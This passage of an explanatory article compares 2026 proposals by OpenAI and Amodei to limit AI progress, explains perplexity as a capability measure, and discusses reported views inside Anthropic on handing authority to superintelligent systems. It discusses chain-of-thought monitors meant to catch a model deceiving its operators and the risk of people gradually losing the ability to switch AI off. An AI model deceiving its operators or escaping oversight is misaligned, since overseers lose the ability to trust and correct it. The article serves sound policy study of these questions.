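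METR's independence is reasonably well protected. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though KSL notes that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR does depend on companies inviting it back, but Amodei's proposed law would remove that pressure by requiring them to let evaluators in.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, later the same day. It proposes two principles for standards that all frontier developers would share.

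The first principle is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Under the second principle, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test for passing the first threshold would be monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. OpenAI says that more capable models have become harder to monitor.

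Altman had spent years arguing for rapid releases, and he admitted that limiting the pace was "not a natural position for me to be excited about". His post, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), describes the limit as a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. The statement also mentions OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other companies were following comparable standards. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future by building it. This promise is stronger than any in the company's Charter, but keeping it would depend on someone recognising in time that control was being surrendered.

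OpenAI wants to measure capability using perplexity alongside other tests, and calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for using it on 22 November in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which published years of the company's internal scores.

### How to compute perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came next.

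Suppose a model predicts three tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4, which is the model's typical probability for a correct token. Perplexity is 1 divided by that number, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

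OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, for which the general formula is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to a correct one. In the example this is ln 4, or about 1.39. Developers also call it cross-entropy loss, and reducing it is what pretraining does.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that Pachocki links to particular scores. The table converts the scores into ordinary perplexity, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as developers normally do.

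| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Not yet reached; Pachocki expects new abilities but does not know which |

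Pachocki chose a measure of pretraining because he thinks this stage produces a model's underlying ability and later training mostly brings it out. Perplexity also has an advantage over computing power, the measure California uses to define a frontier developer. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, a limit on computing power will not account for the improvement, but a limit based on perplexity will.

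Small differences in the score seem to matter enormously, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, a point that Pachocki stressed, according to the Free Press Journal. A regulator who set a limit of 0.8 in 2023 would have been guessing. Pachocki wants limits soon because he expects AI-assisted research to produce a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. OpenAI's scores improved sharply during 2026, which it attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. METR's explanation for Anthropic's progress was nearly the reverse. The two companies may differ, but their progress was also measured differently, and METR's index would pick up improvements from later training that perplexity misses.

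### Perplexity and people

Mint's *Explained* sets out the four weaknesses Pachocki listed in the measure. Developers use different test data and different mixtures of training data. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Letting a model reason step by step makes it much more capable without changing its score. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what people write is unpredictable even in principle.

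Perplexity's weakness in measuring reasoning is probably the most serious one for a safety limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and from models that reason before they answer, so a perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI built until the end of 2025. OpenAI therefore wants other tests as well, but it has not said how to combine them when their results conflict.

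Comparing companies is a more practical problem. OpenAI's scores come from a fixed sample of its own internal code, and Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) warns that they can't be compared directly with scores on other data. One solution is for every company to use the same sample, which Microsoft apparently tried. Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reports that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's data, and that Mustafa Suleyman welcomed the initiative. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* quotes Microsoft's AI chief as saying that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. A model that has trained on a lot of similar code will do better on the sample without being more intelligent. If the sample leaked, a company could also train on it to get a very low score, though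 a limit would tempt companies to make their models look less capable than they were.

A more serious problem with using perplexity to set a limit "relative to people" is that people are bad at predicting tokens. Redwood Research found in 2022 that humans did worse at it than even fairly small language models of the time, which could hardly hold a conversation. By this measure AI overtook people years ago, long before anyone would have called it superintelligent. Perplexity can therefore show that one model is ahead of another, but not how far either is ahead of a person.

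To find that out, someone would have to give people and models the same work, such as a month-long research project. This is slow and expensive, and it gets harder as models improve, because the human judges may not understand the best answers. The result also depends on which people take part and what tools they have. OpenAI would let the limit rise as human capabilities grow. If a chemist with an AI assistant counts as more capable, each new model raises the human baseline and, with it, the limit on the next model. If she has to work without AI, the baseline will hardly move for decades.

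### The missing numbers

Amodei's fifth principle and OpenAI's second are nearly the same rule, since both would stop a model at a capability threshold until its safeguards caught up. The main difference between the proposals is that Amodei's speed limit controls the time between model generations, while OpenAI's ceiling controls how far AI may get ahead of people.

| Proposal | Trigger | Remedy | Who decides | Exceptions | Missing number |
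|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's speed limit | A much stronger model finishes training | 60 to 90 days before it helps build its successor | Congress sets the wait, and a qualified agency can extend it | Safety work, if the law follows Anthropic's trial | How much stronger the model must be |
| Amodei's pacing rule | A model reaches a capability threshold without matching safeguards | No training or no release | The authorities | None named | The thresholds, and how much safety must improve |
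| OpenAI's ceiling | AI gets too far ahead of people | No further increase until the limit rises | "Society" | None, but the limit can change | The permitted distance, and a unit for it |
| OpenAI's thresholds | A model reaches a score based on perplexity and other tests | Proof of sufficient safeguards before going further | Not specified | "Some degree of judgment" in interpreting the standards | The first score, and the level of monitorability |

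Amodei's proposal is more specific than OpenAI's. It gives a length of 60 to 90 days, which a legislator can write into law and an inspector can check, although the trigger remains vague. OpenAI's proposal contains no binding number, and PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is where he expects new abilities to appear, not a limit.

The conditions for going past a limit are just as unsettled. Pachocki's example of a sufficient milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that he doesn't say how anyone would measure progress towards it or who would verify it. If a new monitor caught 90% of a model's attempts to deceive its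 operators in tests, OpenAI could call it a successor and continue, while a stricter rival might insist on 99.9%. Agreeing on a single percentage would matter more than choosing between perplexity and some other score.

OpenAI can reasonably answer that it published its proposal to start a discussion, and that one company shouldn't set limits for everyone. It also gave something up by publishing its scores, because competitors now have a much better idea of where it stands. But The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found that no other developer had agreed to a common limit when Pachocki proposed it. Until one does, OpenAI can go past 0.70 without breaking any promise.

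### Should people hand over control?

Five days before the two proposals, Madison Mills reported on the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to share the view that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it, according to her colleague Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Others strongly contest this view. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that humans should surrender their free will to AI. NDTV Profit reports that he called such claims "absurd".

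The report and the denial do not quite contradict each other, because some employees may expect people to hand over authority while their chief executive thinks they should not. Authority is also different from free will. A city that lets an AI control its traffic lights has handed over some authority, but its residents can still vote to switch the AI off. They would lose much more if the AI ran so many services that nobody dared to switch it off. This could happen gradually, without anyone choosing it. The reporting doesn't show how many employees hold the view or whether it has influenced any decision at Anthropic, so it is poor evidence about the company's plans.

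Altman and Brockman's statement does not mention the dispute, though its title reads like an answer to it. The question is whether a superintelligence that reliably wanted what is good for people would still need a limit. OpenAI's first principle implies that it would, because people can't really control a system they don't understand, however kind it is. Amodei wants humans to stay involved in building AI, but he ties his restrictions to safety and security, so models could keep improving without a ceiling as long as the safeguards kept up. An employee who looks forward to a safe handover could therefore accept all five of his principles as precautions along the way, but would have to reject OpenAI's ceiling.
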